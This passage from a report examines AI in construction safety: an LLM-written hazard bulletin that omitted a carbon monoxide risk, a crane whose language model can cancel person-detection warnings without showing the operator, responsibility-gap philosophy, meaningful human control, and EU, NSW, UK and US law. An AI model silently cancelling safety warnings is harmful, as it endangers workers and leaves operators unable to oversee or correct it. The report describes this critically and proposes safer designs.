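Forty construction management professionals then rated the three bulletins out of five. The average marks ranged from 3.50, for how well a bulletin guided workers' actions, to 4.20, for compliance with regulations. Completeness scored 3.98, yet the trenching bulletin missed a potentially fatal hazard, the carbon monoxide that can build up when crews use diesel heating around a trench in cold weather. The system had relevant documents on each part of the problem but did not connect them. The published averages do not show whether any of the professionals noticed the omission.

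Some of the advice was also too vague to follow. The crane bulletin included an instruction to reduce a crane's permitted load if the manufacturer gave no cold-weather rating, but it didn't include a figure for the reduction, so a crane driver would have to find one elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues don't describe any step at which a person must approve the bulletin. The bulletin links to its sources, so a reader can compare a statement with the company's manual. But readers can't use the links to find what the bulletin omits, and checking it fully against the documents is unrealistic. The three main policy documents alone contain about 314,000 words, which would take about 22 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

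A foreman who receives the bulletin ten minutes before work can do little more than see whether it makes sense. He would do better to spend a few minutes listing the day's main hazards before reading the bulletin, then check whether it leaves any out.

### The crane operator who watches

A language model can also influence a machine directly. *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes an automated mobile crane that lifts 2,400 kg concrete blocks onto a retaining wall. One program plans the block's path, and another sets a warning whenever it detects a person in the camera picture. ChatGPT 5 then examines the picture and can cancel the warning if it judges that the person is outside the construction area or far enough from the crane. If the warning remains, the control system suspends the lift until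 the person has left.

Xiao and colleagues claim that professional operators monitor the crane and can intervene at any time, so key decisions remain attributable to the operators. This is fair for some decisions. An operator who sees somebody under the block and lets the lift continue has made a choice, and others can ask him to explain it. But the language model decides whether to cancel a warning about a person, and Xiao and colleagues do not describe any display that shows the operator the original warning or the reason for cancelling it. Without one, he could dispute the cancellation only if he spotted the person himself.

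The operator would also have little time to step in. In the experiments, the crane stopped about two to three seconds after a person appeared in the construction area, long enough for somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second to cover roughly three to four metres. An alert operator might stop the crane sooner, or he might wait because the software usually handles it. Xiao and colleagues report no test in which an operator had to step in, so there is no evidence for either.

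About six of the 35 lifts ended with the block one to three centimetres out of place. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a worker could help position it. That would bring the worker close to a heavy suspended load, in the area where the crane is supposed to stop if a person is detected. Someone would then have to decide whether the crane could keep moving, and Xiao and colleagues do not say who.

To support the claim of attribution, the contractor would need a record of every warning and cancellation, what the operator could see at the time and what he did. A safer design would let the language model add warnings but never cancel them. With this design, the crane would stop more often for people passing at a distance, although a fixed boundary drawn on the camera picture could prevent some of those stops.

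### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places special duties on the suppliers and users of "high-risk" AI. The list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Different provisions cover AI inside machinery.

Scheduling software that gives the hardest jobs to the fastest workers would probably be high-risk, while software that considers only trades, locations and delivery times probably would not. A camera system that records which named workers are not wearing helmets monitors behaviour, and is probably high-risk if the contractor uses the record to evaluate people. A camera that only detects an unidentified person near an excavator is a less clear case. A gate that checks cards against a fixed list may not count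 as AI.

The bulletin-writing software appears to fall outside Annex III's employment category, because it neither assigns tasks to individuals nor evaluates them. That category deals mainly with unfair treatment and surveillance, but a briefing that leaves out the risk of carbon monoxide could lead to a death without any unfair treatment or surveillance.

Article 14 requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, but this is weak protection, since experiments have found that instructions do not prevent the bias.

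Article 26 applies to the deployer, which on a building site would usually be the contractor using the system. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, stop using it while it may present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

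The requirement for "support" may be the most useful part of Article 26 for a site with too many alarms. The Act sets no minimum time for checking an alarm and no maximum number per person. But a contractor that gives a safety officer 109 alarms a day and one hour to check them would struggle to show that the officer had the necessary support.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The change took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

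### New South Wales' law on digital work systems

New South Wales uses a much broader definition. Its Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 covers any "algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform", which includes the simple card gate and the bulletin writer as well as the scheduler. Parliament passed the Act on 12 February 2026 and it received assent on 18 February, according to SafeWork NSW's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* and the parliamentary record. McDonald (2026), in *NSW regulates WHS risks arising from Digital Work Systems*, calls New South Wales the first Australian state or territory to regulate digital work systems in its workplace safety law.

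The Act adds two main provisions. Section 19(3)(c1) makes clear that a business's existing duty to protect workers covers risks from its use of digital work systems. Section 21A requires the business to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the allocation of work by such a system does not put a worker's health or safety at risk.

Section 21A also lists risks that a business must consider. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that went to the upper house, lists four: excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. The upper house amended the bill, but McDonald, writing after it passed, lists the same four.

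Trench collapse is not one of the four listed risks, but a scheduler that sends a crew into an unshored trench would still come under the general duty in section 21A, because it puts workers at risk by allocating work. The missing carbon monoxide warning fits section 19(3)(c1) better, since the bulletin informs workers but does not allocate their work. A contractor that considered only the listed risks could overlook both dangers.

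McDonald reports that Sophie Cotsis, the minister for work health and safety, said "managers are responsible for the human impact" when businesses delegate tasks to a harmful algorithm. The two provisions place the duty on the business rather than on managers, which makes it difficult for a contractor to argue that the scheduling software, rather than the company, sent the crew to the trench.

Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*, written for government agencies, suggests that an inspector might ask whether an agency has assessed how the system could affect workers' physical and mental health, whether it has decided if controls are necessary, and whether it checks that they work. A supplier can help with the assessment, but the agency needs evidence that it considered the risks itself. A building contractor could use the same questions before it relies on scheduling software.

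The Act also lets union officials who hold a safety entry permit require a business to help them access and inspect a digital work system relevant to a suspected breach. They can already inspect such systems, but they may need help because a scheduler's screen may show the day's assignments without the settings that produced them. Officials must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. The business could change the settings in that time, so an inspection will reveal more if the business has kept earlier versions.

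Most of the Act is not yet in force. According to SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*, the main provisions will start on a date the government announces, at least one month after the regulator publishes guidelines on the inspection power. The regulator must consult the public before publishing them. Until the main provisions start, the general duty to protect workers still applies to risks from software.

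National policy may also change. Safe Work Australia, which develops the country's model safety laws, warns in its guidance on AI at work that changing an existing AI system, as well as introducing a new one, can create or alter risks, according to FoodProcessing's *WHS guidelines released on risks of AI in the workplace*. In October 2026, a safety review proposed new protections for Australian workers from AI and workplace surveillance, according to a trade union statement, ACTU's *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*. If the national model laws come to cover substantially the same matters as the New South Wales Act, the state's minister must review the Act.

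## Who is responsible when the machine chose

The New South Wales Act places a duty on the business that uses the software, but a legal duty does not settle who deserves blame. After the invented accident, everyone the surveyor might ask has an excuse. The supplier had described the update in a note, the equipment hirer does not run the site, the site manager never touched the software, and the supervisor was busy with another truck. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether such excuses can all be valid, leaving nobody responsible when a machine injures someone.

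### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has several meanings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook on AI, separates three of them with the example of a scientist who drops a tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If she drops it because a fly gets in her eye and she stumbles, she is causally responsible for the deaths but does not deserve blame. If she drops it on purpose, she is also morally responsible, meaning that others may rightly blame or punish her. Role responsibility covers the duties of her job, such as checking the tubes for cracks.

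The truck, the update, the moved fence and the surveyor's walk across the strip all helped cause the collision. The surveyor is not to blame for crossing it, because the strip looked like open site. Before anything went wrong, the site manager had a role responsibility to keep people away from the trucks.

Accountability and liability are different again. A site manager may have to account to the client for moving the fence, and may have a good explanation. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm or be punished for it, and it does not always coincide with fault. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, while a supplier that releases a reckless update may owe nothing if the trucks hit no one.

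### Matthias's argument

The claim that nobody may be morally responsible for a machine's action goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. With some machines, nobody has enough control or knowledge.
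3. It is therefore unfair to hold anybody responsible for what those machines do.

The first premise fits the way people treat ordinary machines. Matthias says an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by telling the operator what the device will do. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is, because candles are not supposed to explode. Sometimes neither is at fault. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Society blames nobody for such an accident and shares the cost.

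His second premise depends on machines that keep learning while they work. Suppose the Mars vehicle photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this data to choose its own route. If it drives into a hole, the technician can point out that he gave no such command. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the misleading data on Mars. Matthias's other examples include lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower. They learn by trial and error, so their designers have to allow some errors, and proving that the lifts will do well on average does not guarantee that any one trip will go well. He adds that a human supervisor cannot restore control when the machine has better information or works too fast to follow.

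Matthias also assumes that society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. This is doubtful for soil haulage, since a contractor can still hire trucks with drivers. Others can therefore ask a contractor to justify choosing driverless trucks. Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote, saying a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers.

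### Testing the premises on the four trucks

People at the supplier wrote the rule that kept the trucks moving in the invented accident; the trucks' software did not learn it. Those people could predict that a truck would drive towards something that might be a person, because they made the change so that it would. The second premise is therefore false for this decision, even though the truck's computer applied the rule on the morning of the accident.

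Matthias's account of operating manuals also helps show who is responsible. The update changed what the trucks would do, but neither the contractor nor the supervisor received the note describing the change, and both still relied on the old description. By Matthias's reasoning, control over the new behaviour had never passed to them.

| Who | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have done |
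|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Trucks would keep moving towards uncertain objects | That the fence would move that morning | Kept the old rule, or waited for the site to confirm the change |
| Equipment hirer | The contents of the note, if anyone read it | That the fence would move | Forwarded the note |
| Site manager | That the fence had moved | That trucks no longer stopped for uncertain objects | Had the map corrected first, or halted the trucks |
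| Supervisor | That a truck had halted at the far end | That either change had happened | Stopped the truck, given a reason to look at it |

Nobody listed in the table knew everything, but the first premise requires only enough knowledge. The site manager could see that an unfenced strip inside a zone for driverless trucks was dangerous without having heard of the update. Even without knowing about this fence, the supplier could expect that fences on a building site sometimes move. Both had enough knowledge and control to deserve some blame for carelessness. The supervisor understood the danger least and had the least chance to prevent it.

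The hirer's responsibility is the hardest to judge. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) sets out two views of when ignorance is blameworthy. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. George Sher holds that people can also be blameworthy for ignorance that comes from their own beliefs, desires and dispositions, even if they never realised they were doing anything wrong. If a clerk at the hirer forgot the note, Zimmerman's view excuses the clerk, while Sher's may not. If the clerk had stopped reading suppliers' notes because there were too many, knowing that some concerned safety, both views would allow blame. An investigator therefore needs to find out why the hirer did not forward the note.

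Matthias's argument is much stronger for a truck that learns. Suppose a truck became slightly less ready to stop each time an uncertain object turned out to be dust, until, after several hundred such stops, it kept moving towards the surveyor. No engineer would have chosen that behaviour or known when it would begin. But somebody would still have decided to let the truck adjust a safety function by itself while people were working nearby. Even here, the responsibility gap covers exactly when and how the truck failed, but not the decision to risk that failure.

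### Several gaps under one name

An accident can also originate in the instructions people give designers. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes three gaps, including the semantic gap, which is the difference between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification engineers build it from. The contractor asked for fewer stops for dust and loose sheeting. It surely also wanted trucks not to drive at people, but it did not say so, and the rule "slow down for uncertain objects" met only the stated request.

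The responsibility gap arises when people help to cause an outcome but lack the kind of control that would justify blaming them. The liability gap is the risk that victims bear their own losses. Under English law, for example, an employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligent driving, but a truck's computer is not a legal person and cannot be negligent, so a victim cannot get compensation that way when the computer is driving.

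Burton and colleagues trace all three gaps to unpredictable surroundings, complicated systems and the transfer of decisions from people to machines. In their example, software puts the probability of a pedestrian at 83% in one video frame and 26% in the next, although a person would hardly see a difference between the frames. Somebody has to decide beforehand how the vehicle should respond to such estimates.

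For these decisions, Burton and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. A design team judges specific borderline cases, compares its judgements with its general principles and with what is technically possible, and revises its judgements or its principles until they fit together. A team that simulated a truck approaching a half-recognised shape would have had to state that it would rather occasionally put a person in danger than frequently lose a few minutes, and might well have changed the rule. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover events after the design stage, so it would not have kept the map up to date when the fence moved.

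In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish different kinds of responsibility and argue that Matthias described only the first of four responsibility gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The supervisor cannot tell the surveyor why the truck kept moving |
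| Public accountability | Public officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A public client that approved the trucks cannot say how they treat uncertain objects |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able to carry it out | The supplier's engineers think that safety on site is entirely the contractor's concern |

A measure that closes one of these gaps can leave the others open. If the truck recorded the reasons for its actions, the supervisor could explain the collision to the surveyor, but only after it had happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore argue that understandable software is not sufficient for responsibility. They say it is not always necessary either, since a manager who puts a vehicle on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour may deserve blame even if nobody understands how it works. Compensation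 also does nothing about a week of near misses, because no one was hurt. Preventing the next accident depends on engineers and managers who take those near misses seriously.

### A new gap or too many contributors

People struggled to assign responsibility long before computers drove trucks. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* lists some of the causes: one crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had left out lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty lay in working out who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The chapter distinguishes it from a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation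 would find nobody responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a large organisation can produce a culpability gap without any AI, when each person has a legitimate excuse for their contribution, and that AI creates new versions of this problem.

The invented accident is mostly a case of many hands, since two changes had to coincide. The surveyor would have remained outside the trucks' zone if the fence had not been moved, and the truck would have stopped for her if the supplier had kept the old software. The supplier can rightly point to the fence and the site manager to the update, but this excuses neither of them, because each change was necessary for the collision. Moral blame is not a fixed amount that the two have to share, so proving that the site manager was careless does not make the supplier any less careless.

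Software makes the old problem worse. A supplier in another city can alter four trucks overnight without any visible change, whereas anyone who looked could see that the ferry's doors were open. Teams usually make the design decisions, and Goetze points out that this spreads causal responsibility thinly across many people. People expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who was responsible. A contractor can reduce this difficulty by recording who approved each update and map change.

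### The case against a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a person can be responsible for a harm without having control at the moment it happens. Its main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He cannot steer during the seizure, yet most people would hold him responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. In the same way, people who choose to use an autonomous machine are responsible for the kinds of harm they know it can do, even if they cannot predict when it will happen. The principal contractor knew that a driverless truck could run somebody over when it hired four of them, so by this argument it is responsible for that kind of harm.

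This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that delegating a decision removes responsibility for it, but it is less helpful for deciding how much blame a person deserves. A driver who has had no seizure for ten years, and whose doctor has approved his driving, also takes a known risk, but few people would judge him as harshly, because the risk is reasonable. Every contractor who lets a truck onto a site knows that it could run somebody over. This contractor had accepted the risk of trucks that stopped for uncertain objects, and nobody had told it that they no longer did. The contractor is easier to criticise for demanding fewer stops without asking how the supplier would achieve them. Even on the chapter's account, a gap in responsibility may remain when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

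Another argument against worrying about the gap draws on construction. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss the philosophers Simpson and Müller, who argue that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept blameless accidents with AI on similar terms, if the risk is as low as technology allows and designers also minimise the risk to each individual.

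Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but reply that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but people are still debating for software that behaves unpredictably. They also object to leaving the standard to technical experts, who may sincerely believe they did everything anyone could expect. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what was reasonable. Similarly, people who walk near the trucks on a construction site should have a say in how readily the trucks stop, because they bear the risk while the contractor benefits from the time saved.

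Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding people responsible is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that emotions such as anger are not appropriate towards an AI system, so people can go on treating the system as an object without undermining how they hold one another responsible. If so, the surveyor should not be angry with the truck, but this does not prove that some person deserves her anger instead. Goetze also thinks that blaming a machine is pointless, but finds it hard to justify singling out any one of the many people behind it.

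Other philosophers doubt that a gap would matter much. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who worry about such gaps to say exactly when they occur and what is bad about them. The Cambridge chapter considers two reasons a gap might be bad. One is that blame prevents further accidents, but a programmer can often correct the software even when no one is at fault. The other is that blame shows respect for the victim, but people can also show respect in other ways, as they do at a funeral.

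The point about prevention works for the update, since the supplier can restore the old rule, but less well for the pressure behind it. A contractor that never has to answer for complaining about lost hours has little reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more generally that people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to prevent harm. They add that victims become less likely to receive compensation, and that people with no proper target for their anger may look for a scapegoat.

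Goetze takes a position between the two sides. He accepts that sometimes nobody is blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that the professionals who developed it still have a duty to take responsibility because of their special connection with it. The supplier could explain the collision to the surveyor, correct the software and help her recover, without waiting for anyone to decide whose fault it was. This response would be welcome after an unforeseeable accident, but here it would be incomplete because the supplier also made an avoidable mistake and ought to admit it.

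### Blame for the nearest person

Scapegoating is the opposite of a responsibility gap, because it puts too much blame on someone who had little control. Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had shown only that a valve had received the command to close, not that it was stuck open.

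The supervisor of the four trucks is exposed to blame. The system's log would show that nobody pressed stop, and a camera in the cabin would show the supervisor looking at another screen. The supplier's decision to let trucks keep moving might be recorded only in a line of meeting minutes. An investigator who began with the easiest evidence to find would therefore look first at the supervisor, who had the least control.

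A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how blame can be assigned in practice. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car struck and killed her. A computer was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide legal guilt, found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found serious design faults. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly as a pedestrian and did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving.

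The investigators also criticised Uber for assessing the risks inadequately, reducing the crew from two operators to one, and rarely checking the recordings that would have shown whether operators were paying attention. The company had no adequate means of dealing with the complacency common in people who watch automation. The board listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as further contributing factors.

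Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the focus on the operator too simple. Uber had chosen to test unfinished software on a public road, and Arizona's authorities had allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both deserve some moral blame, at least until they can show otherwise, and that both owe Herzberg's relatives and the public an explanation.

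Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because she could have put the phone away. The more convincing complaint is that the criminal law addressed her failure but not the company's decisions. The supervisor in the invented accident would have a stronger case than Vasquez, because looking at a halted truck was part of the job and another supervisor in the same position would probably have done the same.

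### What meaningful human control requires

One response to both failures is to design a system so that someone has the kind of control that makes it fair to blame them. Campaigners in debates about autonomous weapons called this "meaningful human control" but did not define it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) develops a definition that can also apply to civilian machines such as self-driving cars.

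They first argue that being in the loop is not enough. A person whose whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but has no information to base it on. The power to change the outcome is not enough either if the person misunderstands what the machine can do or cannot respond properly in the circumstances.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that a system must meet two conditions. Under the tracking condition, it must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that this person must know enough about the system's abilities and limits, understand that others may rightly hold them to account, and be capable of carrying out that role.

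The four trucks fail the tracking condition in two ways. First, the supervisor's most important reason for stopping a truck is to avoid hitting people, and the update made the trucks respond less to that reason and more to the contractor's wish to save time. Second, the trucks' map did not reflect a relevant fact, that the fence had moved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply the condition to people and machines together, so the site could meet this part of the condition without more capable trucks, through a rule that nobody moves a fence until the supervisor confirms that the map is correct.

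The supervisor also fails most of the tracing condition. They presumably understood that others would hold them to account. But they did not know that the trucks no longer halted for uncertain objects, and they had little time to act because they were attending to another truck. Blaming the supervisor for the collision would therefore be unfair, even though they had a working stop button.

However, the condition requires only one suitable person, who may be elsewhere. The supplier's engineer who approved the update knew the software's limits and could have withheld it. If she also understood that she might have to answer for how the trucks behaved around people, part of the outcome traces back to her. If the supplier taught her that site safety was someone else's job, it created the gap in active responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe.

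Meaningful control does not always need somebody watching. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs, which could remain under such control without a human supervisor because its surroundings are predictable. Trucks in a securely closed zone with an accurate map might therefore be under meaningful control even when their supervisor is not watching. On an open site, attentive supervision might not be enough if the supervisor has not heard about the latest update.

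The theory's weakness is how much it leaves to judgement. Two reasonable people could disagree about whether a morning's briefing gives a supervisor "sufficient" knowledge. Limiting the reasons to moral ones rules out convenience, but a contractor hurrying to finish a flood wall before winter also has a moral reason to save time, and the two conditions provide no way to weigh that reason against the danger to a surveyor. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask before work starts. A contractor could ask the supervisor what each truck will do when its software has low confidence in a decision, and keep the trucks parked if the answer is wrong.

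### When a supervisor makes a bad system look safe

Improving the supervisor's position may also distract from the more basic question of whether the contractor should use the trucks at all. Green raises this problem in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people generally cannot do the checking that the policies require. In his view, the policies then do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes faulty algorithms seem acceptable and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to frontline staff.

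The same thing can happen in a contractor's risk assessment. One column lists the danger that a truck will fail to recognise a person, and the next lists a supervisor's ability to stop the truck, so the danger looks controlled. If the supervisor cannot react in time, the contractor has accepted an unsafe truck on paper, and the supervisor will take the blame for an accident.

Green's evidence comes from government decisions, where a person typically reviews a recommendation about someone's case, and it does not fully apply to moving machines. Human intervention sometimes works on a mine or building site. In one case, workers saw an autonomous drill rig stray into their area and had the control room stop it.

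Green proposes that an agency justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, rather than simply remove the humans. The public would then have a chance to review the decision. A contractor could apply the first two steps to its trucks by counting the supervisor as a protection only against dangers that supervisors have caught in tests.

A contractor could test a supervisor by placing a dummy in a truck's path in an empty yard and recording whether the supervisor stops the truck in time. The supervisor would have to succeed 29 times in a row for the contractor to be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below one in ten, because a supervisor who misses one dummy in ten still has about a 5% chance of stopping for all 29 (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). People also tend to pay more attention when they know they are being tested than they do on an ordinary shift. Even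 after a perfect result, the supervisor might still miss one person in 15, which is far too many if the truck cannot stop by itself.

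## Legal duties of contractors, suppliers and supervisors

Both safety law and civil law apply to an accident like the surveyor's. Safety law requires employers, suppliers and workers to prevent harm, and a regulator can act against those who don't, even if nobody has been hurt. Civil law determines who pays the injured person.

### Britain's general duties

Most British workplace safety law is based on the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires employers to ensure their employees' safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", which includes providing safe machinery, training and supervision. Section 3 extends the duty to other people whom the business may affect. The surveyor works for a subcontractor, so the principal contractor's duty to her falls under section 3.

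These duties apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. A contractor that hires driverless trucks must control the risk just as it would with drivers. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, says that the law applies whatever the technology, and that any use of AI affecting workplace safety needs a risk assessment and suitable controls. It places the main responsibility on the "dutyholder", the person or organisation that creates the risk.

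In 1996 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of the chemical company Associated Octel after a flash fire burned a contractor's worker inside one of its tanks. The company argued that the contractor had been free to do the job in its own way, but the Lords held that repairing the tank was part of the company's undertaking. A court would probably reject a similar argument from a construction contractor that leaves the driving to software.

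The words "reasonably practicable" limit the employer's duty. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, courts have weighed a risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and have excused employers only when these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. If each of the four trucks earns £150 an hour, halting them all for half an hour to correct the map would cost £300, which is trivial compared with the danger of running someone over. An employer has a better defence if nobody could have foreseen the danger.

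The employer must also prove that defence. *R v Chargot* (2008) followed the death of a man whose dumper truck overturned. The House of Lords held that prosecutors must show that the employer exposed someone to a risk, but need not identify exactly what the employer did wrong. HSE could therefore prosecute a contractor without explaining why a truck's software misread a person. The offence lies in creating the risk, so the contractor in the invented accident probably committed it before the surveyor reached the strip, when the trucks kept running after the fence moved.

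HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27. Its earlier statement, dated 31 December 2025, did not include this commitment. The current statement sets no limit on how many machines one person may supervise, so a contractor has to justify the number it chooses.

### Coordinating a British site

The *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* divide safety duties among the companies on a site. Regulation 13 requires the principal contractor to plan, manage and monitor the construction phase and coordinate safety. Under regulation 15, each contractor must also plan, manage and monitor its own work. A subcontractor that brings a driverless excavator must therefore run it safely, while the principal contractor must make sure the excavator's route doesn't cross another firm's footpath. In August 2026 the government's legislation website listed no outstanding changes to the Regulations.

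Regulation 27 requires enough separation between vehicles and pedestrians or, where that is not reasonably practicable, other protection, and it applies easily to driverless trucks. Regulation 28 is harder to apply because it requires the driver or operator of a vehicle, or a person directing them, to warn anyone its movement may endanger. It is unclear whether a supervisor who can stop a driverless truck but not steer it counts as its operator. A sensible reading would let an automatic horn give the warning and hold the contractor responsible if the horn failed, but the regulation's wording doesn't settle the point.

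### Which employer OSHA can cite

In the United States, the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires each employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause its employees death or serious physical harm. The federal safety agency, OSHA, also enforces detailed standards on matters such as guardrails, but the trade magazine AWCI Construction Dimensions (2026) reports that it still has none for robotics. An inspector who investigates a driverless truck must find an older standard that fits or rely on the general duty clause.

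OSHA's *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999), which the agency still listed as current in August 2026, guides inspectors on sites with several employers. It defines four employer roles, and one company can hold more than one of them.

| Role | Who holds it | What OSHA expects |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | The company that caused a condition violating a standard | Not to create such conditions |
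| Exposing employer | A company whose own workers face the hazard | To look for hazards with reasonable diligence and protect its workers as far as its authority allows |
| Correcting employer | A company responsible for fixing the hazard, such as a guardrail installer | To take reasonable care in finding violations, and to correct them |
| Controlling employer | The company with general authority over the site | To take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations |

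A principal contractor would usually be the controlling employer, and the surveyor's firm an exposing employer. The contractor cannot avoid its role simply by disclaiming authority over safety. In one of OSHA's examples, a construction manager has no authority over safety under its contract but decides whether a subcontractor must start work before the guardrails are up, so OSHA treats the manager as a controlling employer. The same reasoning would apply to a manager who follows a schedule written by software, because the manager can still change it.

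Reasonable care can excuse a company that misses a hazard. OSHA gives the example of a carpentry firm that inspects guardrails on every floor twice a day and immediately repairs any reported damage. OSHA would not cite the firm for a guardrail broken after the last inspection. A contractor that checked its fences as carefully might avoid a citation if another firm had just moved one. In the hypothetical accident, however, the contractor's own site manager moved the fence.

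In another example, a general contractor relies on a skilled electrician's assurance that an installation is safe, and OSHA does not expect the contractor to test every outlet. A contractor could try to rely on a software supplier in the same way, but it would have to show that it had asked about safety. The contractor in the invented accident asked only for fewer stops.

The lack of a robotics standard matters most here because OSHA can cite only exposing employers under the general duty clause. A software supplier with no workers on the site is not an exposing employer. OSHA could treat it as a creating employer only if its update caused a violation of an existing standard, and an update that makes trucks less likely to stop might not. The controlling contractor has similar protection when the endangered workers work for another employer, although general construction standards, such as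 the one requiring regular inspections by competent people, may still apply to it.

An exposing employer, meaning one whose own workers are exposed to the hazard, has fewer defenses. In the July presentation *D.C. Circuit Ruled on Exposing Employer Defenses in Multi-Employer Worksite Case*, Rath and Idzik (2026) describe an accident at a well where several contractors were working. One company opened a valve without closing another, and a corroded pipe burst, killing or severely injuring three workers. OSHA cited a different company, TCP Specialists, for failing to keep its crew at a distance. TCP argued that it had neither created the hazard nor controlled the release of pressure. The appeals court ruled against TCP because it controlled where its employees stood.

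The surveying firm also controls where its surveyor works, but TCP's supervisor had recognised the hazard. OSHA would need evidence that the firm knew about the gap in the fence or would have found it with reasonable diligence.

Enforcement varies by state. AGC Houston, a contractors' association, reports in *Cornerstone Spring 2026* that OSHA has regularly issued multi-employer citations in Texas since a 2018 appeals court decision. States that run their own safety programmes need not adopt the federal policy on these citations. One such state is Nevada, where Bedrock Robotics has deployed excavators.

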